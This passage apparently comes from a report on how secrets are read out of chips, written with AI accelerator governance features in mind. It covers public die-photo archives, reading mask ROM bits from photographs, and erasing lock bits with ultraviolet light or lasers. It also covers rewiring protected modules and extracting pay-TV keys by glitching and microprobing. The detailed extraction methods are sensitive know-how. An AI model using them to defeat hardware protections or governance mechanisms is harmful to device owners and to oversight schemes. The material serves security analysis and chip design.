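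Area is the other problem, because photographing all 628 mm² of the RTX 3090's die at 10 nm per pixel, which is coarse for an 8 nm process, would take about 6.3 trillion pixels per layer, some 1,800 times as many as McMaster's unfinished i960. A full reconstruction would take far more patience than a hobbyist has. But an attacker who only wants a key needs to photograph just the small memory that holds it, so an accelerator's total area offers little protection once the attacker knows where that memory is.

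### The archives

No single archive covers everything. *Every processor die anyone has photographed and given away*, from sheets.works, is the closest thing to a census of the freely available pictures. It gathers 356 processors from 1972 to 2024, about a fifth of them from 1985 or earlier, and credits most of the work to a handful of people, chiefly Pauli Rautakorpi, ZeptoBars, McMaster and Fritz. It leaves out other kinds of chip and anything without a free licence.

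The individual collections differ a great deal in what they hold. The nodes and dates below are minimums.

| Collection | Size | Age of chips | Finest node | Layers below the top metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siliconpr0n | 149 entries in October 2014, many more since | 1975 to 2022 | 12 nm | For some chips, down to bare silicon |
| ZeptoBars | Individual dies, posted since 2012 | 1970s to 2020s | 130 nm | For some chips |
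| Ken Shirriff's blog | Articles on individual chips | 1970s and 1980s | 3 µm | Yes, down to single transistors |
| CPU Graveyard | 1,502 die shots from 167 manufacturers | 1970s to 2020s | 7 nm | For some chips, mixed with design drawings |
| Fritzchens Fritz | More than 450 pictures in 2016 | Up to 2020 | 8 nm | Lowest metal, by infrared from behind |

Siliconpr0n, also called The Silicon Archive, is the most useful of these for judging what amateurs can do. It publishes zoomable maps of whole dies, often with the original pictures. The count of 149 is badly out of date. In *McMaster die shots*, a thread on a collectors' forum, McMaster (posting as johndmcmaster, 2023) said he had thousands of die images waiting to go up, many from other contributors. He also showed a 12 nm test chip and asked for more of them for a research project. The site keeps some projects private until their owners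 can release them, so even an accurate count of its public projects would be too low.

ZeptoBars covers a wider range of chips and focuses less on processors. Its posts from 2024 and early 2025 cover Soviet amplifiers, a microwave oven's controller, a fast USB chip and a microcontroller that costs 1.5 cents. The microcontroller's die is only about half a millimetre across, so small that the first two were lost. Shirriff covers fewer chips in much more depth. His ARM1 article uses a museum's die photograph and other people's simulation of the chip to explain how the chip's registers store each bit.

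CPU Graveyard's number is the largest in the table but the least informative. According to the wiki, which anyone can contribute to, manufacturers produce most die shots. Its *Category:Dieshot pages* includes design layouts, such as one for Alibaba's Hanguang 800 AI chip, and the administrator's scratch page. The wiki's newest picture, added in August 2026, shows the die of an AI system, the Cerebras CS-4, but it is only about 1,400 pixels wide and probably comes from the company. Texplained's picture of an 8-bit microcontroller is nearly 13,000 pixels wide and shows the bare silicon.

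### The law on publishing die images

A chip's layout has its own form of legal protection. In the United States, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gives the owner of a layout, which it calls a mask work, ten years of exclusive rights to reproduce it and to sell chips containing it. The owner must register the layout within two years of first selling the chip. The act also allows anyone to reproduce a layout in order to teach, analyse or evaluate it, and a European directive of December 1986 makes a similar exception. The best-known American lawsuits under the act were about companies selling rival chips. Whether posting a detailed photograph could infringe is largely untested, but the exception fits what most archives do, and many of the chips in them are too old to be protected.

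Copyright in a die photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, which is why archives attach licences. Photo copyright causes more everyday trouble than mask-work law. CPU Graveyard's *Category:Dieshot pages without valid license* lists 203 pages, many for AMD processors. Publishing a program read from a chip is riskier than publishing the picture. Software has its own copyright, which lasts much longer than the ten years of mask-work protection, and laws against bypassing copy protection may apply to the extraction.

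### The newest processors and accelerators

Photographs of new chips now appear within months of their release. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Panther Lake-H high-res die shot emerges* reports that Kurnal, the analyst who annotated the RTX 5090 die, published pictures of Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor in March 2026, and that Intel had never released any. Someone other than Kurnal had opened the package. The processor consists of three dies, and the one with the processor cores uses 18A, Intel's most advanced process.

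That die came out blurry, while the graphics die, made on a different process, was much clearer. HotHardware's *Intel Panther Lake-H High-Res Die Shots Reveal 18A CPU Design* attributes the blur to 18A's power wiring, which runs along the back of the silicon. If other manufacturers adopt the same arrangement, the metal will obstruct infrared imaging and probably laser attacks from behind. Later in 2026, another photographer got usable pictures of the same kind of die without opening a chip. He used an ordinary camera with a close-up lens to photograph uncut wafers that Intel had brought to the Computex trade show (HotHardware, *High-Res Die Shots Unpack Intel Panther Lake's 18A Tiles In Stunning Detail*). A picture of a very new die is therefore not always evidence that someone can open one.

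AI chips have been photographed too. Kurnal published die shots of Nvidia's GB10, the 3 nm chip in its DGX Spark desktop AI computer, and measured the whole assembly at 12.91 by 29.55 mm. From these pictures, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that the chip's basic computing units were 13.5 per cent larger than those of related Nvidia chips on an older process, though Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA GB10* notes that it's unclear which chips the firm compared. Kurnal also photographed two generations of Huawei's data-centre accelerator. The newer Ascend 910B appears to have 25 AI cores, compared with 32 in the original, on a die nearly 50 per cent larger, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The difference suggests that the Chinese factory thought to have made the 910B packs its transistors less densely than TSMC does.

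Commercial laboratories examine chips in more detail. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers a data-centre GPU that the company removed from an eight-GPU server. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark, TSMC 3nm) Process Analysis* (2026) uses electron microscopes to examine the structures and materials of the GB10's transistors and wiring, which Kurnal's pictures don't show.

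The labels on an amateur's die photo are partly guesswork. Kurnal could only suggest which blocks of the Panther Lake die handled video and display. He also labeled one interface Thunderbolt 5, which Tom's Hardware repeated, but HotHardware says the chip has Thunderbolt 4.

A stored key is much smaller than anything these pictures show. In the RTX 5090 photograph, the cache appears as 2 MB chunks, according to Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory*. Each chunk holds nearly 17 million bits, and a typical key has 128 or 256. SRAM holds its bits as voltages, which disappear when the power goes off and don't show in a photograph at any resolution.

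An attacker can still use the image to find the right spot on a working chip. Huang expects people to combine infrared imaging with laser probing, in which the beam heats that spot. The heat can slightly change the chip's power consumption, by an amount that depends on the data stored there.

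## Reading a program from photographs of mask ROM

A mask ROM is a grid of wires with room for a transistor at every crossing, and each crossing normally stores one bit. The manufacturer sets all the bits in a single layer of the chip to save money, according to IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024). A clear photograph of that layer therefore contains the whole program, but as a field of dots that doesn't show where one byte ends and the next begins.

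Reading the memory through the chip's pins is hard when nobody outside the company knows the debugging protocol, so Goodspeed and others photograph many of these chips instead.

### Where the bits are

A contact ROM, also called a via ROM, stores each bit as the presence or absence of a tiny metal plug connecting a transistor to the wire above it. On older chips with little wiring on top, the plugs are visible as soon as the die is clean. A modern chip with ten or more layers of metal could bury the plugs, and someone would have to remove the layers above them first.

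A diffusion ROM stores its bits in the silicon at the bottom of the chip. The manufacturer adds impurities where it wants a working transistor and leaves them out elsewhere. Hydrofluoric acid removes the layers that hide this pattern. CAPS0ff could only vaguely make out the bits on a signal processor from Toaplan's arcade games until the wiring above them was gone. If the acid is left on a little too long, the middle of each bit loses its distinctive colour and only a dark border remains.

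Implant ROMs are the hardest to read because they have a transistor at every crossing and all the transistors look alike. The manufacturer gives some of them an extra dose of impurities, which changes the voltage at which they switch on. The difference is invisible even on a bare die, so the photographer has to apply a stain, called a Dash etch, that makes the ones slightly darker than the zeros.

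Stored bits look different on different older chips. *Two dies in one package* (2021), on Ken Shirriff's blog, shows a ROM in which each 1 looks like an oval bubble. The bubble is a thin spot in the insulation, where the metal comes close enough to the silicon to form a transistor. Intel's 8087 maths chip stored two bits in each transistor by varying the transistor's size, so anyone reading the ROM had to distinguish more than two shapes.

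Someone can read a program from an archived die photograph without having opened the chip, even if the photographer never tried to read it. *decoding rom* describes an attempt on the TMS0801, a calculator chip from 1972, using a photograph that John McMaster had published. Small rectangles on top of the metal mark the transistors, and a patent had already given a good idea of the contents.

### Marking the bits

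Anyone patient enough can type the ones and zeros by hand. Rompar, which Adam Laurie published in 2013, may have been the first public program to automate some of this work. The user lays a grid over the photograph, and the software reads a bit from the image at each crossing. Chris Gerlinsky published a similar tool, Bitract, in 2019. Both rely on a perfectly regular grid. That saves effort on a small ROM, but on a very large one the camera or the stitching software may shift some bits off the grid. Some 4-bit microcontrollers also have an irregular layout, with fewer columns in the last group.

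Goodspeed wrote MaskRomTool to get around these problems. The user draws a line along each row and down each column, and the software marks a bit wherever two lines cross. The lines can tilt to follow the photograph. At first, sorting the crossings into rows took twenty minutes for 100,000 bits. Goodspeed then sorted the bits by horizontal position, which almost groups them into columns, while correcting for the tilt. The new method arranges hundreds of thousands of bits almost instantly.

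To tell ones from zeros, the software measures the colour at the centre of each bit and draws a histogram showing how many bits have each brightness. In a good photograph the histogram has two humps, and the user sets the threshold in the gap between them. The choice of colour matters, because bits that differ clearly in green may look identical in red or blue. Goodspeed also avoids image formats that discard detail to save space, since they can cause errors in the software.

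Goodspeed's worked example is the boot ROM of Nintendo's Game Boy, a 256-byte program (2,048 bits) that runs when the console starts. It is a via ROM, so it needs no delayering or staining. For the *gbrom tutorial*, he took 22 pictures at 50× magnification and joined them with Hugin, a panorama program. A translated copy of the tutorial, *We extract the GameBoy firmware from the photo of the chip*, adds that he opened the chip with nitric acid and cleaned it in acetone in his home lab.

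Goodspeed first marked 64 bits. The green channel had the widest gap in brightness, so he used it and set the threshold at 172. After he marked all 2,048 bits, the curve was smoother and 151 looked like a better choice. That change would flip any bit with a brightness between 151 and 172, so a threshold that suits one corner of the ROM may not suit the rest.

MaskRomTool then flags overlapping bits, rows of different lengths, and bits whose brightness is close to the threshold for the user to review. If dust completely hides a bit, the user can set its value by hand or mark it as ambiguous. For diffusion ROMs that have spent too long in acid, the software can measure a strip of pixels instead of one and take the darkest, which catches the border around each bit.

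### Finding the order of the bits

At this stage the Game Boy ROM is a table of ones and zeros, 128 across and 16 down. Chip designers arrange memory to suit the circuit, so the eight bits of a byte may sit far apart. The photograph doesn't show which way up the memory goes, or whether a dark spot means one or zero.

McMaster's Zorrom tries many arrangements until the bytes match something the user expects. Goodspeed expected the Game Boy's program to begin with the hexadecimal byte 31, an instruction that sets the stack pointer, the address where the processor keeps temporary data. Zorrom tried 80 arrangements, covering every combination of four rotations, two mirror images, two meanings of dark and light, and five reading orders.

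Two of the 80 matched. The correct one set the pointer to FFFE, near the top of the Game Boy's memory, which is a sensible place for it. The other set it to 4711, an address in the cartridge's read-only memory, where the processor can't store anything.

A single known byte is a weak test. If wrong arrangements produced random bytes, 80 attempts would give about 0.3 false matches on average (80/256). Two known bytes would reduce that to about 0.001 (80/65,536). Knowing how a program is likely to start is therefore very useful, and people who have studied other programs for the same processor often know this.

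Goodspeed estimates that Zorrom's solver works for about half of the chips people try it on. With Gerlinsky's BitViewer, the user searches by hand, regrouping the columns on screen until the bits make sense. GatoROM, the decoder Goodspeed built for MaskRomTool, covers all of Zorrom's arrangements and records where each bit came from, so a user can select a byte and see its bits highlighted on the photograph. This makes an almost correct arrangement easier to fix. Later versions can also search for readable text or for patterns the user writes in advance.

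Goodspeed's *A Disassembler for ROM Recovery* (2025) presents a tool that needs fewer hints. A disassembler turns bytes back into processor instructions, and his version also grades the result for correctness. The wrong order tends to produce nonsense, such as instructions that don't exist or jumps to empty memory, so a good grade suggests the right order. Nonsense is harder to recognise on a chip where nearly every byte is a valid instruction.

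Some chips store their bits in a much stranger order. The Toaplan processor rearranged both rows and columns according to an irregular table, which a volunteer worked out partly by comparing two nearly identical programs. CAPS0ff couldn't tell whether Texas Instruments had intended this as protection. According to the group, tracing the circuit that selects each memory address always reveals the order, but can take a lot of effort. Scrambling the bits delays an attacker who can already see them, because the circuit that unscrambles them is on the same die.

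A key stored in mask ROM contains no instructions or text that would show an attacker which arrangement of the bits is right. But if there are only 80 plausible arrangements, there are at most 80 candidate keys, and an attacker with some data encrypted under the right key could try them all in well under a second.

### How many mistakes to expect

If the software misreads one bit in 1,000 and the mistakes are independent, a reading of the Game Boy's 2,048 bits would contain about two mistakes on average and have about a 13 per cent chance (0.999^2048) of being perfect. For a ROM of N bits and an error rate p, the expected number of mistakes is Np, and the chance of a perfect reading is (1 − p)^N.

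A 32 KB ROM has 262,144 bits, so at an error rate of 0.1% per bit, one reading would contain about 262 mistakes, and a perfect reading would be practically impossible. Comparing it with a second independent reading would show where nearly all the mistakes are, even if the second is no more accurate. The two readings disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which should happen for 2Np(1 − p) bits, or about 524, where N is the number of bits and p is the error rate. Checking those bits on the photograph would take about an hour and a half at ten seconds each.

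A mistake stays hidden only if both readings get the same bit wrong. Since a bit has only two values, two wrong readings always agree. The expected number of hidden mistakes is Np², or about 0.26. If the person checking the disagreements resolves them all correctly, the chance of a completely correct ROM is about 77 per cent.

| ROM | Misread bits | Mistakes in one reading | Disagreements between two readings | Mistakes shared by both |
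|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 32 KB | 1 in 1,000 | 262 | 524 | 0.26 |
| 32 KB | 1 in 10,000 | 26 | 52 | 0.003 |
| 1 MB | 1 in 1,000 | 8,389 | 16,760 | 8.4 |

The error rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a clean photograph may produce fewer errors. Goodspeed writes in his documentation for MaskRomTool, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, that a few thousand bits might come out without an error but that larger projects always need corrections. For ROMs of tens or hundreds of kilobits, he recommends marking the same memory several times and comparing the results. He had ROMs in this range in mind for the tool, and *A Tool for Reverse Engineering Mask ROM Firmware* (2023) refers to extracting tens of thousands of bits.

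The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two readings contain independent errors. Two people marking the same photograph may both mistake the same speck of dust for a bit. If even a tenth of the mistakes in a 32 KB ROM came from dust or damage common to both readings, about 26 would go undetected instead of 0.26. Goodspeed therefore prefers to compare different photographs. Cleaning the die between photographs should help, and using a second chip with the same program would be better still.

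Programs have some redundancy that helps reveal misread bits. A wrong bit may produce an impossible instruction, and many programs include a checksum, a number calculated from their contents, which will not match if a bit is wrong. A random key has no such redundancy, but it is only a few hundred bits long. At an error rate of one bit in 1,000, a single reading of a 256-bit key has a 77 per cent chance of containing no errors. If one bit is wrong, an attacker can flip each of the 256 bits in turn and test the result.

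### Sega's processors and the volunteer typists

CAPS0ff ran into most of these problems while reading a family of processors from Sega arcade machines, often called TGPs. The group had put eleven chips from the 315-5xxx series into one batch. CAPS0ff's *Sega 315-5XXX ULAs* (2017) reports that three of them were gate arrays, general-purpose logic that Fujitsu had wired to Sega's order, and contained no program to read. The other eight were Fujitsu signal processors, three MB86233s and five MB86234s.

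After volunteers began turning photographs of the ROMs into bits, the quality of their results started to fall. In November 2017 the group compared photographs of the two chip types and traced the decline to the MB86234. Fujitsu had made it on a slightly finer process, which made some of its bits harder to read at 20× magnification.

The group cleaned the MB86234 chips and photographed them again at much higher resolution. On one of the worst chips, a bit that looked like a white blob at 20×, much like a speck of dust, was visible as a small plus sign at 100×. The higher magnification made the pictures much harder to stitch together, but the group solved most of those problems. A finer manufacturing process can therefore make a working method less reliable, though here a stronger lens recovered most of the detail.

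The volunteers, whom CAPS0ff calls typing monkeys, copied the bits from small tiles of the photographs. At two bits a second, one person would need about 36 hours to type a 32 KB ROM, so sharing the work saves each person a lot of time. CAPS0ff planned to have software read the new photographs as well, compare its output with the typists', and recheck only the tiles that disagreed. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so their errors are closer to independent, as the arithmetic requires.

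The dies offered another possible check. In each of two pairs of MB86234 chips, both chips carried the same identification number despite having different Sega part numbers. If matching numbers meant matching programs, each pair would provide two copies of one ROM, and comparing them could reveal errors caused by dust on one chip. The group had not yet compared them. In May 2018, CAPS0ff (2018) still listed the TGP ROMs among its works in progress, so the work was slow even for a group with many helpers.

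### A synthesiser and the Clipper chips

Goodspeed has also used MaskRomTool on more obscure chips. His published examples include the ROM of a Zilog Z8, a microcontroller in a module from a Wersi music synthesiser. In December 2023 he added support for the Z8's bit arrangement to the tool. Once the tool supports an arrangement, reading another chip of the same type takes less work.

He had also photographed a chip with far more serious secrets, the Clipper chip, or MYK-78, which the US government announced in 1993 for use in encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of it so that the government could decrypt calls when it had the authority. The chip resembles the governance features proposed for AI accelerators more closely than anything in a games console does, because a government wanted a function inside a device that someone else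 owned.

Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* reports that people thought the chip was tamper-proof. Goodspeed opened one and published a photograph of its die on 24 April 2009. The photograph proves only that he opened the chip, though the museum presents it as proof of how easy it is to open and reverse-engineer one. There was also less to discover by then, because the government had declassified Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, in June 1998.

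The Clipper chip's best-known weakness could be exploited without opening the chip. Every transmission included a field that would let the agencies find the key, and the chip checked that field with a 16-bit value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that someone could keep trying fake fields until one passed. The phone would then encrypt normally, but the agencies couldn't recover the key for that call.

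Goodspeed later recovered the program from a related chip, the MYK-82. His documentation, as copied on ecosyste.ms, describes a "completed dump of the ROM" from the MYK-82 in a Fortezza card, a plug-in security card that the US government used. The published files include all the ROM's bits and extra photographs for correcting errors. O'Reilly's contents page for his 2024 book, *Microcontroller Exploits*, lists a chapter called "Clipper Chip Diffusion ROM". No Starch Press' index for the book lists the MYK-82 on that chapter's first page and hydrofluoric acid four pages later, which suggests that he had to delayer the chip.

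Crypto Museum describes the MYK-82 as the processor of the Fortezza Plus card, which was suitable for information up to Top Secret, and says the chip contains building blocks for secret algorithms such as BATON. If those blocks are logic gates instead of code, the ROM wouldn't reveal them. It also wouldn't reveal a key unique to one card, because a mask ROM can't hold one. So Goodspeed's result makes public the program that the cards share, but it doesn't show that anyone can decrypt what a particular card protected.

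### What a designer should assume

Designers should treat any code or key in mask ROM as public if an attacker can resolve its bits. The first reading may take months of work, but after that anyone can download the result.

The examples above all come from chips much older than today's accelerators, and most had features large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Imaging a 4 nm chip would require an electron microscope and much cleaner delayering, but the bits in a mask ROM would still be visible in a clear enough image.

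Publishing the code in a ROM does little harm if the chip's security never depended on keeping that code secret. For example, a boot ROM that checks new software for the manufacturer's signature needs only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An attacker who photographs that key gains nothing directly. Storing a secret key that decrypts software for every chip in the model line would be much worse, because an attacker could recover it from photographs of a single chip.

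Even well-designed code can help an attacker who reads it. IOActive describes using a recovered ROM to plan a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that makes a processor skip or misread an instruction. The attacker can learn from the code which instruction to disturb, and a fairly unsophisticated person can carry out the attack without a six-figure budget. CAPS0ff similarly read the boot ROM of a Taito protection chip to look for test commands that might release the rest of its memory.

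A manufacturer could encrypt the ROM's contents so that a photograph would show only meaningless bits. The chip would need the key to run the program. A photograph could reveal a key stored in mask ROM, so the manufacturer would have to keep the key in programmable memory or build it into the logic.

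## Extracting keys and locked programs from programmable memory

Programmable memory can't be read from a photograph the way mask ROM can. Flash and EPROM store a bit as electrons trapped on a floating gate, a piece of silicon surrounded by insulation, where they can stay for decades. The electrons change the voltage at which a transistor switches on, which the chip detects when it reads the memory, but they make no visible difference to the chip. Writing an antifuse leaves a physical rupture, but it is too small to see.

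The chip itself can still read its whole memory. Manufacturers need to check that a program has been written correctly, so most microcontrollers can send their memory contents out through the pins. A lock bit, also called a security fuse, turns this function off in the finished product. Despite being called a fuse, it is often a flash or EPROM cell with the same physical weaknesses as the memory it protects. Most people without a large laboratory have therefore attacked the lock, or the wires that carry the data, rather than trying to read the stored bits directly.

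### Erasing the lock with ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 250 nm gives trapped electrons enough energy to escape. EPROM chips used to come with a quartz window so that engineers could erase them this way. Flash chips have no window because engineers erase them electrically, but their cells are similar enough that ultraviolet light can erase them too, once someone has removed the plastic.

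Bunnie Studios' *Hacking the PIC 18F1320* describes how Huang tried this on a small microcontroller made by Microchip. Hackaday (2005) recommended it in September 2005 as an overview of how such hacking goes. Huang got four chips from a friend and had a failure-analysis laboratory open three of them, at about $50 each. On the die he noticed a regular pattern of metal shields over transistors, with about as many shields as the chip had lock bits. Designers rarely cover a single transistor completely with metal, so the shields revealed where the lock bits were.

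Huang filled the memory with a known pattern and put the chip in an ordinary EPROM eraser. This erased the pattern but left the lock bits intact, whereas an attacker wants to clear the lock bits and keep the program. He got around the shields over the lock bits by tilting the chip, because light that arrives at an angle can bounce off the silicon, hit the underside of the shield and reflect back down onto the floating gate. To protect the program, he covered it with a piece of electrical tape, cut and placed by hand under a microscope. After a couple of attempts he had cleared the lock bits and could read most of the pattern, though he lost part of it because the tape hadn't quite covered the memory.

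This is home-lab work, except for opening the chip, which Huang paid to have done. The data was only his own test pattern, but in a commercial product it would have been the program. Manufacturers normally write the same program into every unit of a product, so a locked program is usually a secret shared by all of them, even though the same memory could have held a per-device key.

Microchip seems to have noticed this weakness. IOActive's *Unmarked Die Revisions* (2007) reports that a second version of the chip, sold under the same part number, had extra metal covering the lock bits. A week later, IOActive (2007) described etching a small hole in that metal. A live wire ran along the edge of the hole, so the analysts stopped before they had removed all the metal inside it. Enough ultraviolet light still got through to clear the lock bits in 45 minutes, and the chip still worked perfectly.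 The new metal probably stopped anyone who had only an ultraviolet eraser and some tape, but not a specialist firm.

CAPS0ff used the same idea on chips that were much harder to replace. Several arcade games by the Japanese company Toaplan had no sound in MAME, the main arcade emulator, because a locked Hitachi microcontroller on each board held a 16 KB program that nobody could read. A MAME developer explained in the comments on a Hackaday article that the microcontroller read the joysticks and coin slots and selected the notes and samples that two other chips played. The article had incorrectly said that the chip stored the games' sound files.

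CAPS0ff first practised on blank chips of the same type (*HD647180 #19, #58, #102 the Terrific Toaplan Triplets*, 2016). The group guessed where the lock bits were from a picture of the die, which resembled other Hitachi parts it had already unlocked. It covered the program memory, exposed the suspected bits to ultraviolet light, and could then read the test chip. To confirm the guess, it repeated the experiment with almost everything but the suspected bits covered. The real chips came in a different package, so the group practised on that package too.

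Even so, the first real chip unlocked correctly but returned no data on three of its eight data lines. Its bond wires were damaged, and CAPS0ff repaired them with electrically conductive glue. A second chip needed the same repair. All three chips from Toaplan boards had damaged wires and none of the test chips did, so the group suspected that the machine that originally attached the wires had marked them. The release notes *MAME 0.181 has been released!* list Vimana, Fire Shark and Teki Paki among the games that gained real sound as a result. A home lab was enough for this work, and the group needed only one chip per game because every copy carries the same program.

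By 2018 this had become routine for the group. CAPS0ff's *Operation Wolf c-chip c-omplete!* (2018) and the older posts on the same page cover a batch of small Microchip parts. About 15 minutes of ultraviolet light removed the protection from one of them and left its program intact. That chip's markings had been removed, but a die photograph and a spare part were enough to identify it. CAPS0ff's *Dump December* (2019) reports similar success with another chip whose label had been sanded off.

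Ultraviolet light failed on a later Microchip part, the PIC16F84, because it erased the program but not the lock at any angle. CAPS0ff tried reading the chip repeatedly while shining a laser pointer at it. A 5 mW red pointer did very little. A green one of the same power let the group read the program, but they could hardly ever repeat the result. A 200 mW red laser worked reliably. The group then moved the laser across the die in small steps and found that the sensitive area contained 14 identical structures, the same as the number of bits in the chip's configuration setting. The light apparently makes the chip temporarily read all of those bits as 1, which means unlocked, even though the lock is still set.

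The group later put filters in front of the strong laser, which cut its power to about 3 mW, and the attack still worked. That suggests the red pointer had failed because of poor aim rather than lack of power.

These methods can damage the chips. In another of the 2018 cases, the readings from a working chip got steadily worse, and CAPS0ff found tiny cracks in the die, probably caused by cooling too fast after opening. The group copied the program just in time. That spring, it also said it was running out of chips that were easy to read.

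### Rewiring a chip from the inside

The C-Chip, which protected several Taito arcade games, is a small circuit board sealed inside a single package. It contains a processor, working memory, a custom chip that connects it to the rest of the game, and a standard 8 KB EPROM that holds part of the game's program. The EPROM isn't wired directly to the package's outside pins, so an ordinary memory reader can't reach it.

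CAPS0ff first looked for a way to read the C-Chip's EPROM that would leave the module working. The boot ROM of the module's processor, which the group had read from photographs, contained a test mode and the 128-byte password for it. If the game's main processor sent the password, the C-Chip would copy its whole EPROM into memory that the main processor could read.

Each byte had to arrive at the right speed, which nobody knew. But after a failed attempt, the C-Chip returned the number of bytes it had accepted, so the group could correct the delay for one byte and start again. This worked very well in MAME, even when the processors' relative speeds were wrong by a factor of ten. In October 2017, CAPS0ff reported that it failed on a real board because the main processor stopped getting answers from the chip as soon as the chip entered test mode.

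The group suspected an instruction at the start of the test mode that changes a signal going to the custom chip. That signal may disconnect the two processors from each other, but nobody fully understood the chip. An emulator reproduces only what its programmers know about a machine, so success in emulation couldn't show whether the real hardware had another barrier.

Next, CAPS0ff cut the EPROM out of an Operation Wolf module, mounted it on a home-made carrier and attached new wires to its pads. Some of the connections were unreliable, and one of the lines that select a memory address didn't connect at all, so the reader could reach only half the memory.

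*Taito C-Chip data by lobotomy* (CAPS0ff, 2018) describes the method that finally worked. CAPS0ff ground away the custom chip and soldered wires to the circuit-board tracks that had connected it to the EPROM. The tracks were about 0.15 mm wide, which made soldering difficult, but still easier than attaching wires directly to a die. The process took roughly three hours per module and destroyed the module. The group extracted the data for Volfied, Superman and Bonze Adventure first, and for Rainbow Islands soon after.

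Operation Wolf took until August because the group had used up its copies of that chip in earlier experiments. A donor sent another, but it contained the program for Superman, probably because someone had swapped parts while trying to repair a board. CAPS0ff recognised the mistake partly because the new reading lacked a misspelt Taito credit that had appeared in the incomplete Operation Wolf reading. A second donated chip, with its sticker intact, had the right program. The group wired up seven chips in total and read six programs. McPhail wrote in *Taito Operation Wolf c-chip* that MAME could now run the original program, about 13 years after he had first written a simulation of it.

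A home lab was enough for this as well, and again the boards shared the same secrets. If each board had held its own key, the early experiments would have destroyed the secrets the group was after, and no other board could have supplied them.

The same approach works on some current products. Zonenberg and colleagues point out that certain microcontrollers have their flash memory on a second die in the same package. An attacker can put needles on the wires between the two dies, or move the flash die to a new package. All the data passes through those few wires, so the attacker needs to know very little about either circuit. The dies in an AI accelerator's package have far smaller and more numerous connections between them, which would be much harder to tap.

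### Pay television and keys kept in RAM

Removing a lock or rewiring a memory works because the data stays in place while someone works on the chip. But keys in ordinary working memory (RAM) disappear as soon as the power goes off. Zonenberg and colleagues note that designers of especially secure products therefore use battery-backed RAM, which the chip can also wipe if it detects tampering.

Many North American cable and satellite boxes keep their keys this way. Gerlinsky (2016), in *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV*, describes an attack on their access-control chip, which as far as he knew had remained secure since the 1990s. The system has several layers of keys:

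- Seed keys are unique to each box. The factory writes them into battery-backed RAM, and they never change.
- A category key is the same for every box authorised to receive channels from a given provider. The provider sends it to each box separately, encrypted with that box's seed keys, and typically changes it every month.
- A program key belongs to one channel. It changes daily or with each pay-per-view event, and arrives encrypted with the category key.
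- A working key decrypts the picture. The chip calculates a new one as often as every 133 milliseconds by encrypting a counter with the program key.

All of this happens inside one chip. Gerlinsky recorded the messages going in and out of it and found no unencrypted keys among them.

He then opened a chip and photographed its 32 KB mask ROM in stages, using a fume hood in his garage. His reading from a single chip had 105 wrong bits out of 262,144, or about one in 2,500. That is better than the one in 1,000 assumed in the previous section, and it comes from a real ROM. The program contained some fixed keys, and a checksum confirmed that he had read them correctly, but only channels with fixed keys use them. The seed, category and program keys were in RAM.

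Gerlinsky could already make the chip misbehave by briefly disturbing its power supply, but he had done this with chips he had removed from their boxes, which disconnected them from their batteries and erased the keys. To get the keys, he had to attack a chip while its RAM was still powered. The tools he showed for this stage included a dental pick and a piece of razor blade cut to shape. He also wrote software to do the access-control chip's whole job, from receiving the encrypted category key to producing a watchable picture. CCC's *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV*, the programme entry for his later talk at a German hacker congress, presents the result as one person's successful low-cost attack on a major system.

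The designers had also secretly altered the standard encryption method, DES, in hardware. Without tracing the circuit, Gerlinsky gave the chip simple data to decrypt, tried flipping different bits of the key in software, and matched the chip's output within seconds.

Gerlinsky said he had spent about $10,000 on one of his microscopes, including its camera and moving stage, though cheaper equipment would have done. The project therefore counts as home-lab work, though the lab was well equipped. He owned a microscope suited to placing needles on a die but didn't use needles for this project.

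Unlike the fixed keys in ROM, the seed keys are different for each box, but those from one subscribed box decrypt the category key that every subscriber's box uses. A provider that identifies the box can stop sending it new keys, which makes the stolen seed keys useless once the category key next changes. According to Gerlinsky, many cable operators changed category keys much less often than monthly, and some kept the same one for years. For those operators, giving each box its own keys did little to limit the damage from a single extraction.

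A power glitch can't expose some secrets, and an attacker then has to touch the chip's internal wires with a microprobe, a needle fine enough to rest on a single wire. Slides by Tarnovsky (2008), a specialist in breaking security chips, show a microprobe reading a data bus, the set of wires that carries instructions and data to the processor. The needle's amplifier has to draw almost no current, or it would disturb the signal. The needle can also force the wire to a 0 or 1 at a chosen moment, so that the processor receives something different from what the memory sent.

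In February 2010 Tarnovsky announced that he had got into an Infineon security chip of a kind computers use to hold encryption keys. Press reports at the time said the work took about six months and involved using acid, removing a protective wire mesh, and placing a very fine needle on the chip's internal wiring. Keys in such chips are normally unique to one computer, so an attacker would have to open another chip for each further victim. Tarnovsky did this for a living, with professional equipment, which makes it a hired-lab result. The public account is much less detailed than Gerlinsky's, and it is safest to treat it as evidence that one very experienced person could do this, not as a measure of what it usually takes.

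### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

Antifuses had a much better reputation than flash before the RP2350 contest. Raspberry Pi had planned to pay the doubled prize of $20,000 only once, for the best attack, but paid each of the four winners the full amount. Three of them, Cullen, Muench and Courdesses, made the chip misbehave, and the fourth, IOActive, read the memory cells directly.

Its team had an idea for reading antifuses but no money to design a test chip. The RP2350 was cheap, anyone could buy it and write to its antifuses, and the contest suggested that the manufacturer would cooperate. TSMC makes the chip on a 40 nm process, and the antifuse memory is a standard Synopsys design.

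In an ordinary transistor, a gate controls whether current can flow along a channel between two contacts. Each cell in the Synopsys memory is a transistor with a contact at only one end of the channel. At the other end, the gate extends over the channel with an extra-thin layer of insulation beneath it. Writing a 1 applies a voltage high enough to rupture the thin layer but too low to damage the thicker insulation elsewhere. Current can then pass between the gate and the contact through the rupture and the channel, which it can't do in an unwritten cell.

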